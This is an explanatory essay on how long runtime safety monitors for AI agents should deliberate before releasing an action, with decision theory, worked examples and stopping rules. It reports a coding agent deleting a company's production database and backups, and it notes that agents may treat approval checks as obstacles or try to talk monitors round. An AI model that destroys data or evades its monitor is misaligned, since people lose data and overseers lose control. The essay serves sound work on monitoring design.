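# How long a safety monitor should deliberate before an AI agent's action is released

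## What a monitor has to decide before an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, send messages or change files. Several developers now pair their agents with a runtime monitor, a second system (usually another model) that judges the agent's actions while it works. Judging takes time and computation, and in the meantime the agent either waits or acts without a verdict. The deliberation budget is the time or computation that a monitor or an agent may use on one decision or on a whole session of work. The right budget depends on what the action could damage, whether the damage could be repaired, and what happens if the budget runs out before there is a verdict.

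How long a monitor should deliberate has become a practical question because agents now take many actions per task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) observes that approving each action becomes less practical as the number grows. More of those actions also change something. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have also made the monitor's effort adjustable, from a single-token verdict (a token is a word or a piece of one) to thousands of tokens of argument.

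### One command, from proposal to execution

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free some space on a storage volume that several teams share. The agent finds a folder whose name looks like leftover test data and writes a shell command that would delete it, but the folder belongs to another team. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes taking a shared resource for a test one as a typical honest mistake. The files are still safe at this point, because the command is only text until the harness, the software around the model, passes it to the operating system.

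The harness first applies fixed rules. Reading a file rarely needs judgement, and a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, settles many other cases. The delete command targets something outside the sandbox, so it needs review. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the reviewer in the coding agent Codex, describes how such a review works. When the agent requests approval, the harness sends the exact request and a compact transcript of the session to a separate reviewer agent, which returns a decision and a rationale. The command runs if the reviewer approves it. Otherwise, the agent has to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

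A monitor may need to look beyond the command itself, and each extra check lengthens its deliberation. The code editor Cursor has a different product that is also called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak point out that a command that runs a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains, so Cursor's monitor can open the file before it decides. For the shared folder, a monitor with similar powers could check who owns the files and when somebody last changed one.

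Checks can also run at other points. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes checks on the user's request before the agent starts and on the arguments and results of individual tool calls. A check can also run at the storage, just before the files are deleted, or afterwards, when a monitor reads the record of the session. The non-profit Partnership on AI, in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across steps, because no single control catches every failure.

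The agent has usually done some thinking before the monitor sees anything, but it was choosing among all the things it might do, while the monitor has one finished proposal to judge. With more thought, the agent might have looked up the folder's owner or moved the files to a recoverable bin. Their aims also differ. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that an agent built to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, so they give the decision to a separate model call with a narrower job.

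The monitor does not always see the agent's reasoning. Codex's reviewer does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning, and Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. A minute of careful thought by the agent may therefore improve the proposed action, but the monitor may still have to start from the command alone, and the user has to wait for both.

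### Holding the action, or watching it

A blocking monitor, such as Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent Claude Code, holds an action until it has given a verdict. This delays every reviewed step, including the great majority that are harmless. Gomes and McPeak avoided a separate classification service because it would have added a network trip directly before every reviewed call. O'Reilly's *Fast Paths and Slow Paths* says synchronous control scales poorly for the same reason, and recommends direct interruption only for the rare cases with immediate or irreversible consequences.

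An asynchronous monitor reviews actions while the agent carries on, and can stop it later. The layered monitoring that OpenAI described in October 2026 includes such reviews, as NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. The agent loses little or no time, but the monitor can't prevent what the agent does before the review is finished. In its software kit for agents, OpenAI warns developers that when a check on the user's request runs in parallel, the model may already have used tokens or run tools before the check flags a problem. OpenAI advises holding the agent until the check finishes if starting it would be too expensive or risky, and running the check in parallel if speed matters more than some wasted work.

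An agent can cause harm faster than a monitor can review its actions. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted thirty hours. A monitor that read the agent's log once a minute would most likely have identified the mistake only after the data was gone. The same monitor would work well for an agent rewriting drafts in its own folder. A system can therefore hold some actions until they have been reviewed and let others proceed while it monitors them.

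### Two ways to be wrong, and the option to wait

A monitor can err by letting a harmful action through, which is a miss, or by stopping a harmless one, which is a false block. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful actions that get through, and the false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that the monitor stops. Because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary work, most of the actions a monitor stops may be harmless even when its false-block rate is very low.

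Releasing the delete command would be a miss, and the other team would lose its files. If the folder had really held the user's own test data, stopping the command would have been a false block, leading to a retry or an interruption. The miss seems much worse, but false blocks also weaken security, because users may respond by switching the monitor off, and it then catches nothing. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who tire of interruptions and switch to a mode with no enforced limits, or who write a standing permission so broad that it covers almost any program.

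At each moment the monitor can release the action, stop it by blocking it or handing it to a human, or keep deliberating. Deliberating longer may improve the verdict, but it prolongs the delay under a blocking monitor and lets the action proceed in the meantime under an asynchronous one. If the monitor has seen only the folder's name, checking who owns the folder could change its verdict. If it already knows that another team wrote to the folder this morning, another thousand tokens of deliberation will probably lead to the same verdict.

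Handing the case to a person also lengthens the deliberation. The person is slower than the monitor but may have information the monitor cannot get. The agent's work need not be lost during the wait. In OpenAI's scheme, the harness records the pending approval instead of executing the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes from the same point when the person answers, which may be much later.

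### What the budget limits

A deliberation budget can limit several quantities, and they do not move together.

Users notice the delay in seconds, while tokens measure the computation, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. Three reviewers reading the same command in parallel use about three times as many tokens as one without tripling the wait, and a busy server adds seconds but no tokens. Lowering the reasoning setting doesn't reliably save time or tokens either. Gomes and McPeak were surprised to find that a model with little reasoning could struggle with the policy, use more time and tokens, and reach a worse answer.

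The cost of monitoring depends only loosely on the number of tokens used, because models differ in price and the operator pays for more than the verdict. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would become impractical for a bank whose agents process new clients to log every model call, reasoning step and tool use. The Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of the agents.

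Human attention is the hardest of these to increase. Gomes and McPeak note, as does Anthropic, that people stop reading prompts carefully after enough repeated ones, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. A monitor that passes every doubtful case to a person to reduce its misses may therefore cause more of them, because the person will approve a harmful request along with the rest.

Whether the limit applies to each action or to the whole session also matters. A cap of five seconds per action limits the wait at each step but not the total, so an agent that makes four hundred reviewed calls in an afternoon could spend over half an hour waiting. Errors add up too, and a false-block rate of one in a hundred would mean about four needless stops in that afternoon. A limit on the whole session caps the total wait, but the monitor then has to divide its time before the later actions are known.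 If it uses most of that time on forty doubtful file moves in the morning, it may have very little left to review a delete command in the afternoon.

Some dangers appear only across several actions in a session. Reading a private file is harmless, and contacting an outside server usually is too, but doing the first and then the second may leak data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore uses a rule that depends on the session's history. Once the session has read data, any call that could send data out moves into the paper's most serious class unless every destination is on an approved list. A monitor that gets a new budget for each action and keeps no record of the previous one cannot connect the two, however long it deliberates.

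### Whether anyone can undo it

A mistaken release matters less if someone can reverse the action. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists; the person or system responsible already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's intervention; and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. A backup of the shared folder meets only the first condition. The user may have no right to restore files on another team's part of the volume, and if an overnight job has run on the empty folder and sent a client a wrong report, restoring the folder won't recall the report. Even a successful restoration may erase what a colleague has written since the backup.

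The means of undoing an action must be prepared before the action runs. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same systems, explains that a deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it, so every tool in the design first saves what the reversal will require. Waghmare and Sufi also require confirmation that the copy has been saved before the call is made. If the save fails, their system no longer treats the action as reversible, and it treats any call it does not recognise as irreversible. *CoAgent* offers no way to reverse an external email or a payment.

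*Kairos* (2026), a design for security checks on agents, moves the monitor's deadline from when an agent proposes an effect to when that effect would become irreversible. Changes to stored data can go into a staging area, where the agent can keep working as if they were final while the monitor decides. A message to an outside party becomes irreversible once the system sends it, so the system can hold it for a while if the agent doesn't need a reply. If the agent needs a reply, as when it requests a web page, the monitor has to decide before the system sends the request.

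The PocketOS deletion led to a simpler version of the same remedy. Railway, the company's cloud provider, gave people 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, but deletions made through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the API. For a monitor, that change is probably worth more than any gain in speed, because a review that takes ten minutes or has to wait for a person can now finish in time to save the data. The window cannot prevent an interruption in service, which PocketOS's customers went through even though the company got its database back.

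### When the budget runs out

Suppose the monitor has five seconds to review the delete command and still has not determined who owns the folder when time runs out. The timeout default then determines whether the harness releases the action (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

Two monitors with the same model and the same five-second budget can behave in opposite ways when time runs out, depending on whether the default is to release the action or block it. If the system releases it (fails open), every timeout on a harmful action is a miss, so a shorter budget tends to raise the miss rate. If the system blocks it (fails closed), a shorter budget tends to raise the false-block rate. A budget in seconds therefore means little without the default. Asynchronous monitoring in effect fails open, because it releases the action at the start, and a late verdict can stop only the part that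 hasn't yet run.

For agents that do authorised security testing, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. Unavailability deserves as much thought as a timeout, because when the monitor's server goes down, the default applies to every action that needs review. Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals and informs the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The monitor may have been slow because the case was difficult, or only because the server was busy.

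A system can fail open for some actions, such as an edit tracked by version control, and fail closed for others, such as a deletion on a shared volume. Blocking can also cause harm. If an agent has moved half of a folder when its next command times out and is blocked, other teams are left with two incomplete copies, and somebody has to decide whether to finish the move or reverse it.

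## Theory: when one more computation is worth its cost

A timeout default determines what happens when the deliberation budget runs out, but someone still has to set the budget. The relevant theory, which long predates language models, treats a computation as an action worth taking only if it is expected to improve the final decision by enough to justify the time and resources it uses.

### From Good's chess programs to metareasoning

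In 1968 the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that a chess program could choose which lines of play to explore by estimating how much exploring each one would improve its choice of move. J. E. Matheson reached much the same idea that year by extending an existing theory of the value of information, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Good later called the idea type II rationality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes his definition, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality, by contrast, means choosing the best action as if thinking took no time or effort.

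A reasoner has reason to stop only because computation has costs. According to Bayesian lore, which Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* traces to Good, free information can only help a decision maker, and the apparent exceptions all conceal a cost. A monitor with unlimited free time would therefore never need to stop deliberating.

In the 1980s Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, applied the idea to medicine, where a doctor who waits for a better diagnosis leaves the patient untreated. Earlier medical software could not weigh the benefit of waiting against the harm of delay. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) gives the example of MYCIN, a program that advised on infections. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify a specimen, MYCIN could not decide until then, although doctors often have to act on early signs of bacterial growth.

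Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, define the expected value of a computation as the increase in the value of the answer minus the increase in the cost of delay. In their simplest model, the value of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), which rises quickly and then levels off, while each second of delay subtracts c. The reasoner should stop when another second would add only as much value as it subtracts, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Doubling c to 0.08 reduces the best time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. Once c reaches k, the reasoner should act immediately.

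A smooth curve of this kind (a performance profile) suits a single process that keeps refining one answer. A monitor often has separate steps to choose from, such as opening a script, looking up a folder's owner or consulting a larger model. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) sets out a theory for separate steps. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop.

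### The value of computation

In Russell and Wefald's theory, as Schut and Wooldridge present it, an agent always has a default action, the one it would take if it had to act now. A computation is useful if it may lead the agent to replace the default with something better. For a computation S after which the agent acts, the value is

V(S) = E[U(α_S)] − E[U(α)] − TC(|S|)

Here α is the default action and α_S is the action the agent would choose after running S. U is the utility of an action's outcome, and E is the expected value, an average over the possible results of S weighted by their probabilities. The last term, TC(|S|), is the utility lost to the time S takes. The agent should keep running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then carry out the default action.

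If the agent would take the same action whatever the result of S, then α_S and α are identical, the first two terms cancel, and only the cost remains. A computation that makes a monitor much more confident is therefore worthless if the monitor would have done the same thing without it.

The formula also assumes that the cost of time depends only on how long S takes, not on which action the agent finally chooses. This is roughly true of a blocking monitor, since the agent waits just as long whatever the verdict. The assumption fails for an asynchronous monitor, where waiting matters little if the action is harmless and a great deal if it is harmful.

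### A ten-second check

Suppose 2% of the actions a monitor judges are harmful. Releasing a harmful action incurs a loss of H = 1,000, blocking a harmless one incurs a loss of 5, and correct decisions incur no loss. The monitor can run a ten-second check, which adds 1 to the loss. The check catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

Without the check, releasing an action has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.98 × 5 = 4.9. The monitor should therefore block every action, including the 98% that are harmless. If it runs the check and follows the verdict, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 2 from misses and 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.245 from false blocks, for a total of 2.245. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by 2.655, or by 1.655 after subtracting the cost of running it.

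All of that gain comes from the actions that the check clears. Out of a thousand actions it clears 933, of which only two are harmful, so a clear verdict lowers the probability of harm from 2% to about 0.21%. With these costs, releasing is the better choice when that probability is below about 0.5%. The check flags the other 67, of which 18 are harmful, and the monitor blocks all 67, as it would have without the check.

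The best course depends on H, the loss from releasing a harmful action. The table gives the expected loss of each course, including the loss from running the check.

| H | Release at once | Block at once | Check, then follow the verdict | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 1.265 | Release |
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.345 | Release |
| 245 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.735 | Check |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 3.245 | Check |
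| 2,000 | 40 | 4.9 | 5.245 | Block |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4.9 | 11.245 | Block |

Excluding the cost of the check itself, following its verdict costs 0.002H + 0.245. This is less than the 0.02H cost of releasing at once only if H is above about 14, and less than the 4.9 cost of blocking at once only if H is below about 2,330. Outside this range the verdict cannot change the decision, so the check would be worthless even if it cost nothing. With its cost of 1 included, the check is worth running only if H is between about 69 and 1,830. Below 69, the monitor should release the action at once. Above 1,830, it should block the action or escalate it to a person or a better check, because this check is too weak to make release worthwhile.

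The check is worth most at H = 245, where releasing and blocking are equally bad and the check gains 4.165 before subtracting its cost. A more dangerous action does not necessarily warrant more deliberation from the same monitor, and past a certain point it should go to a different monitor or be refused.

These answers are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. If the check caught 80% of harmful actions instead of 90%, its gain at H = 1,000 would fall to 0.655, which is less than its cost. The share of actions that are harmful matters as much. At H = 1,000, the original check is worth its cost only if that share is between about 0.14% and 3.6%, and a developer whose agents rarely do harm may not know the share to within a factor of ten.

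### Looking one step ahead

The calculation above assumes that the monitor must decide as soon as the check finishes. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption. A monitor that relies on it follows a one-step, or myopic, rule. It runs whichever check has the highest value on its own and stops when no single check is worth its cost. The full definition of a computation's value, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates, instead counts the improvement from performing the computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

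The difference matters when two computations help only if both are run. Let H be 5,000. A clear verdict still leaves a 0.21% chance of harm, so releasing the action would have an expected loss of nearly 11, compared with about 5 for blocking it. The monitor would block the action whatever the verdict, so the check on its own is worth −1, and under the one-step rule the monitor blocks without running the check.

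Suppose the monitor can also run a second check, with the same cost and accuracy as the first and independent errors. Two clear verdicts reduce the chance of harm to about 0.02% and the expected loss from releasing to about 1.1. If the monitor blocks at the first flag and releases only after two clear verdicts, wrong decisions add 1.48 to its average loss. Checks add another 1.93, since the monitor doesn't always need the second. The total of 3.41 is below the 4.9 for blocking at once, so the first check is worth running, but only because a second can follow it.

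In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, but they still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine. The single-step assumption can evidently be wrong and still be useful, at least in a game where the player will have many more moves, but a monitor deciding whether to release a payment may not get another chance to act.

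### Choosing computations as a decision process of its own

Hay, Russell, David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony corrected the theory by treating the choice of computations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting in stages under uncertainty. The state is the list of results so far. At each stage the reasoner either runs another computation, which reduces utility by c, or stops and takes the option that now looks best. The value of a policy (a rule that assigns a choice to every state) is the expected utility of the option it finally takes, minus c times the expected number of computations. In the example with H = 5,000, the state after one clear verdict is valuable because the monitor can still run the second check, and that value is now included in the value of running the first.

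Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule would continue, the best policy would continue too, so the rule's only possible error about when to stop is stopping too early. A developer can trust the rule when the result is another check, but needs to be more careful when the result is a verdict. They also proved that stopping is right if the rule would stop now and in every state that further computation could reach.

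The expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the worked example at H = 1,000, a monitor that blocks everything loses 4.9, and one that knew the truth would avoid that loss. Each check costs 1, so the best policy runs at most 4.9 checks on average. Raising H to a million does not change this limit, because the monitor can always block, so it never gains more than 4.9 by deliberating. Long deliberation can be worthwhile only if blocking itself causes a large loss, as when somebody urgently needs the action.

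The limit applies to the average, and a single case may take far longer. This can happen when the evidence keeps returning to balance because each result that flags the action is followed by one that clears it. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best policy is certain to stop eventually but has no maximum number of computations. A system that cannot tolerate an occasional very long review needs a separate deadline, which their model can include if the state also records the time or money already spent.

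Some small problems have tighter limits on how many computations are worth running. Suppose one option has a known value, the other succeeds with an unknown probability, and the reasoner can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. If each simulation carries a penalty of one hundredth of the value of success, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations, according to a formula from Hay and colleagues. An exact solution takes a lot of computation when there are more options, so they propose a "blinkered" policy, which plans any number of computations ahead but considers only one option at a time. In simulated choices among 25 options, it did better than every other policy they tried. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty per simulation fell, because it soon stopped simulating when no single simulation could change its choice.

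Their experiments with the board game Go are closer to the problem of a session budget. A program could run a fixed number of simulated games for each move and save any it didn't use for later moves. It stopped simulating once the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, which the researchers had set by trial. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against a version with a standard method of choosing simulations. Running one more computation now means giving up what it would be worth later. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate that later value accurately, but a single fixed value worked well enough. A monitor with a budget for the whole session could save time for later actions in the same way. Unlike moves in Go, though, an agent's dangerous actions don't come at a predictable rate.

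These models also assume that the evidence is available whenever the reasoner wants it, but in an agent's session it arrives gradually and may change. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, asks when a computation is worth starting. Starting early leaves more time to finish, but the result may rest on evidence that turns out to be incomplete or wrong. In Zhang's example, a system must answer a question about a text soon after the question arrives. If it guesses the question in advance and is right 60% of the time, it answers on time in 60% of cases. If it prepares a general index instead, it is always on time but does more work. The timings are assumed, not measured on a language model. A monitor has a similar choice while the agent is still writing its command. Looking up who owns the folder will probably help whatever the command turns out to be, but if the monitor judges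 a half-written command, it may have to discard the verdict.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Metareasoning also takes time. If a monitor has to calculate whether another check is worthwhile, it seems to need a further calculation to decide whether that calculation is worth making, and so on. Even one level can be too much, since Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the problem those computations were meant to solve. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved hardness results for three settings that they believe most real metareasoning systems would have to deal with. Good's procedure for chess was simple enough to be nearly practical, but Russell and Subramanian judge it far from optimal.

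One reply is that calculating how long to think can take very little time. Horvitz and Breese treat this time as a constant in their equations. In their numerical example, it takes a hundredth of a second to decide whether to think for nine seconds or two, which is clearly worthwhile without a third level of reasoning. But when planning a computation makes it run faster, it may be best to spend a large share of the total time on planning, and their model gives the best division between the two. However, their closed-form formulas require knowing how quickly the answer improves, which may be unknown when a monitor faces an unfamiliar command.

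Designers can also do part of the metareasoning in advance. Russell and Wefald developed a way to compile it so that a program can quickly estimate the effect of each computation while it runs. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, a 1989 paper, proposes studying past problem-solving offline, with more weight on the problems the system is likely to meet, to help it decide in real time. For the ten-second check, the developer would work out once that the check is worth running when H is between 69 and 1,830. The monitor would then only have to estimate H and compare it with those two numbers.

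A program can learn such a rule when nobody can derive it. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Russell, Hay used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train a rule for choosing simulations in the board game Hex. The training started from an established method and produced rules that outperformed it when the number of simulations was small, which is when choosing well matters most. Researchers have since trained language models with a reward based on the value of computation. The training may take a lot of time and computation, but it ends before the first real decision.

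Russell and Subramanian go further, calling an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine and in the same environment. The designer then looks for the best program overall and need not show that each deliberation is the best possible. I can think of no better description of what a monitor's developer does, since the developer sets a budget and a default for thousands of future actions together.

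Compiled and learned rules can fail in cases that nobody expected. If the agent gains access to a payment system, for example, the old estimates of H may be badly wrong, and a monitor that only looks up its two numbers cannot detect the error. Russell and Subramanian make the related point that the earlier shortcuts were useful, but there was no reason to suppose they were optimal.

### Wald's test, where the best stopping rule is known

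Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, is the best stopping rule for choosing between two hypotheses when evidence arrives one piece at a time. For a monitor, the hypotheses are that the action is harmful and that it is harmless.

After each piece of evidence, the monitor updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the evidence so far if the action is harmful, divided by its probability if the action is harmless. It blocks the action when the ratio reaches an upper threshold, releases it when the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise gathers more evidence. If the developer will accept blocking a fraction α of harmless actions and releasing a fraction β of harmful ones, the upper threshold is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower is approximately β/(1 − α). With α = 1% and β = 5%, the thresholds are 95 and about 0.05.

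Suppose the monitor can repeat the ten-second check with independent errors. A flag is 18 times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one (90% against 5%), so each flag multiplies the ratio by 18. Each clear verdict multiplies it by about 0.105 (10% against 95%). One flag is not enough to block the action, but two raise the ratio to 324, and the monitor blocks it. Two clear verdicts lower the ratio to 0.011, and the monitor releases the action. After one of each, the ratio is about 1.9, close to its starting value of 1, and the monitor continues checking.

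A harmless action needs about 2.2 checks on average and a harmful one about 2.4. The error rates are lower than the developer's targets, at roughly 0.3% false blocks and 1.2% misses, because each verdict moves the ratio so far that it overshoots the threshold. A monitor that ran a fixed number of checks would need three, with a majority vote, to meet the same targets. At H = 1,000, Wald's test also reduces the expected loss, including the loss from running the checks, from 3.245 with a single check to about 2.47.

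Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with both error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the action is harmful or harmless. The theorem takes the error rates as given, so the developer has to choose them, and should consider how common harmful actions are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

The proof requires every observation to be independent of the others and to come from one of two fixed, known distributions. Harmful actions vary more than this, so a check that catches 90% of them may catch nearly all the blatant ones and few of the subtle ones. The proportions can also shift when the agent starts a different task.

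Repeated checks by one model are unlikely to be independent either. Suppose the check would miss half of its missed harmful actions every time, because the file that reveals the danger isn't in its input. One action in a thousand is then harmful and passes every repetition. At H = 5,000, these actions alone would add an average loss of 5 per action reviewed, more than the 4.9 lost by blocking everything, so no number of clear verdicts could justify a release. Wald's ratio would still fall by a factor of nearly ten with each repetition, and the monitor would release the action after the second. Checks that draw on different evidence, such as the contents of a script and the ownership record of a folder, come closer to the independence the theorem requires, unless an adversary controls both.

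## Theory: algorithms that can be stopped at any time

Wald's test assumes that every check finishes, but a monitor may run out of time partway through one. The user may cancel the wait, or the agent may make an irreversible payment while an asynchronous monitor is still reading a file. The monitor's usefulness at that point depends on the kind of algorithm it runs.

### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

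Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the term "anytime algorithm" while studying problems like that of a robot classifying objects on a conveyor belt. Somebody behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. A later answer is no better than none, even if it is correct. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies because the belt may speed up or several objects may arrive together.

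An anytime (or interruptible) algorithm returns an answer whenever somebody stops it, and the answer normally improves with running time. Dean and Boddy also wanted a system to be able to suspend and resume such an algorithm with almost no overhead. Many methods of numerical approximation already worked this way, as did game programs that look further ahead when they have time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys their use in fields where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the expense.

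A performance profile gives the expected quality of the answer after each amount of running time. Dean and Boddy describe profiles in which quality rises in a straight line, rises and then levels off, or shows diminishing returns, where each second adds no more than the one before. A one-shot procedure produces its answer after a fixed time, and running it longer doesn't improve the answer. Dean and Boddy treat it as returning the "null reaction" before that time, which for a monitor is the timeout default. They expect one-shot procedures to do well when the available time varies little and few other tasks compete for it, or when the procedure needs only a small part of the time usually available.

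A developer can measure a monitor's profile by running it on actions already labelled harmful or harmless, stopping it at different times and recording its miss rate and false-block rate at each. An average curve hides the differences between cases. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) therefore uses a table that gives the probability of each level of quality after each amount of time.

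### The best stopping time for a simple profile

Suppose a monitor releases the action unless it finds harm. L is the expected harm from releasing at once, and each second of delay costs c. The chance that the monitor would still miss a harmful action after t seconds is e^(−t/τ), where τ sets the speed of the search. After τ seconds the monitor would still miss 37% of harmful actions, and after 2τ seconds 14%. The expected loss from stopping at time t is

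loss(t) = L e^(−t/τ) + ct

As in Horvitz and Breese's model, the monitor should stop when the gain from another second, here (L/τ)e^(−t/τ), has fallen to its cost, c. This gives

t* = τ ln(L/(cτ))

This holds whenever L exceeds cτ. Otherwise the monitor should release the action at once.

In the example of the ten-second check, 2% of actions were harmful and each would cause a loss of 1,000, so L is 20. A ten-second delay adds a loss of 1, so c is 0.1. If τ is 5 seconds, then L/(cτ) is 40 and t* is 5 × ln 40, or about 18 seconds. After about 18 seconds, the monitor misses one harmful action in 40. The expected loss is 2.34, of which 0.5 comes from misses and 1.84 from delay.

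If the harm is a thousand times larger, the best stopping time rises by only 5 × ln 1,000, or about 35 seconds, to 53 seconds. This is because the chance of a miss on this curve halves every 3.5 seconds, and ten halvings divide it by about a thousand. The expected harm remaining at the best stopping time is cτ, here 0.5, however large L is. With L at 20,000, the monitor can therefore miss only one harmful action in 40,000. No developer is likely to have enough labelled examples to confirm a miss rate that low, so the 35-second figure depends heavily on the assumed curve.

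The table compares that curve with two others. One levels off at 1% because the monitor's input never contains evidence of some harmful actions. The other falls more slowly, as 1/(1 + t/τ), which might happen if the remaining harmful actions were increasingly hard to detect.

| Chance of a miss after t seconds | Best time, L = 20 | Expected loss | Best time, L = 20,000 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
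| e^(−t/5) | 18 s | 2.3 | 53 s | 5.8 |
| 0.01 + 0.99e^(−t/5) | 18 s | 2.5 | 53 s | 206 |
| 1/(1 + t/5) | 27 s | 5.8 | 995 s | 200 |

When the curve levels off at 1%, the best time hardly changes, but an expected harm of 200 remains however long the monitor deliberates. With the slower curve, the thousandfold increase in harm adds about 16 minutes to the best time instead of 35 seconds. Blocking every action immediately gave a loss of 4.9 in the same example, less than any loss in the last column. The formula compares only release times. It leaves out the option of blocking immediately and the harmless actions that the monitor wrongly stops, so a developer has to check separately whether deliberation is worthwhile.

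The best time depends more on the speed of the search than on the size of the harm. If the developer's estimate of L is half the true value, the best time is only 3.5 seconds longer than the formula gave. Doubling τ from 5 to 10 seconds raises the best time from 18 to 30 seconds. An adversary who can slow the monitor down is in effect increasing τ.

### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

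A contract algorithm needs to know its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if it is stopped early. A monitor with a minute to review a script might read the script, then the files it calls, and write its verdict only at the end. If it were stopped after 40 seconds, it would have no verdict. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones, but may have trouble using the extra time if the deadline is extended.

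A contract algorithm is a natural choice for a blocking monitor with a fixed timeout, because the developer sets the deadline. An asynchronous monitor may be unable to predict when the agent will reach an irreversible step.

In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The system runs it with a time limit of 1 second, then again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the answer from the longest run it has finished. After 15 seconds, the runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are complete, and the 16-second run would finish at 31 seconds. If the interruption comes just before then, the system has taken almost 31 seconds to produce an answer that a single 8-second run would have given, which is nearly four times as long. This worst-case ratio approaches four as the runs get longer. If the interruption comes just after a run has finished, the ratio is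 about two.

No other growth rate does better than doubling. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the worst case approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4 when r is 2 and 4.5 when r is 1.5 or 3. Slow growth wastes time on earlier runs, and fast growth leaves too much time in an unfinished one. Bernstein and colleagues credit Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing with proving in 1999 that no sequence of runs on one processor, however irregular, can guarantee a factor better than four. Under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve that factor, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

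The factor applies to time, and errors can increase by much more. Suppose a contract monitor has the simple profile above, with τ at 5 seconds. A single run of 18.4 seconds misses 2.5% of harmful actions. If the monitor instead doubles its budget with each run and is interrupted at the worst moment, it may have only the answer from a run a quarter as long, which misses 40%. A processor four times as fast would make up the difference, so *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the factor as a trade-off between speed and resilience to interruption.

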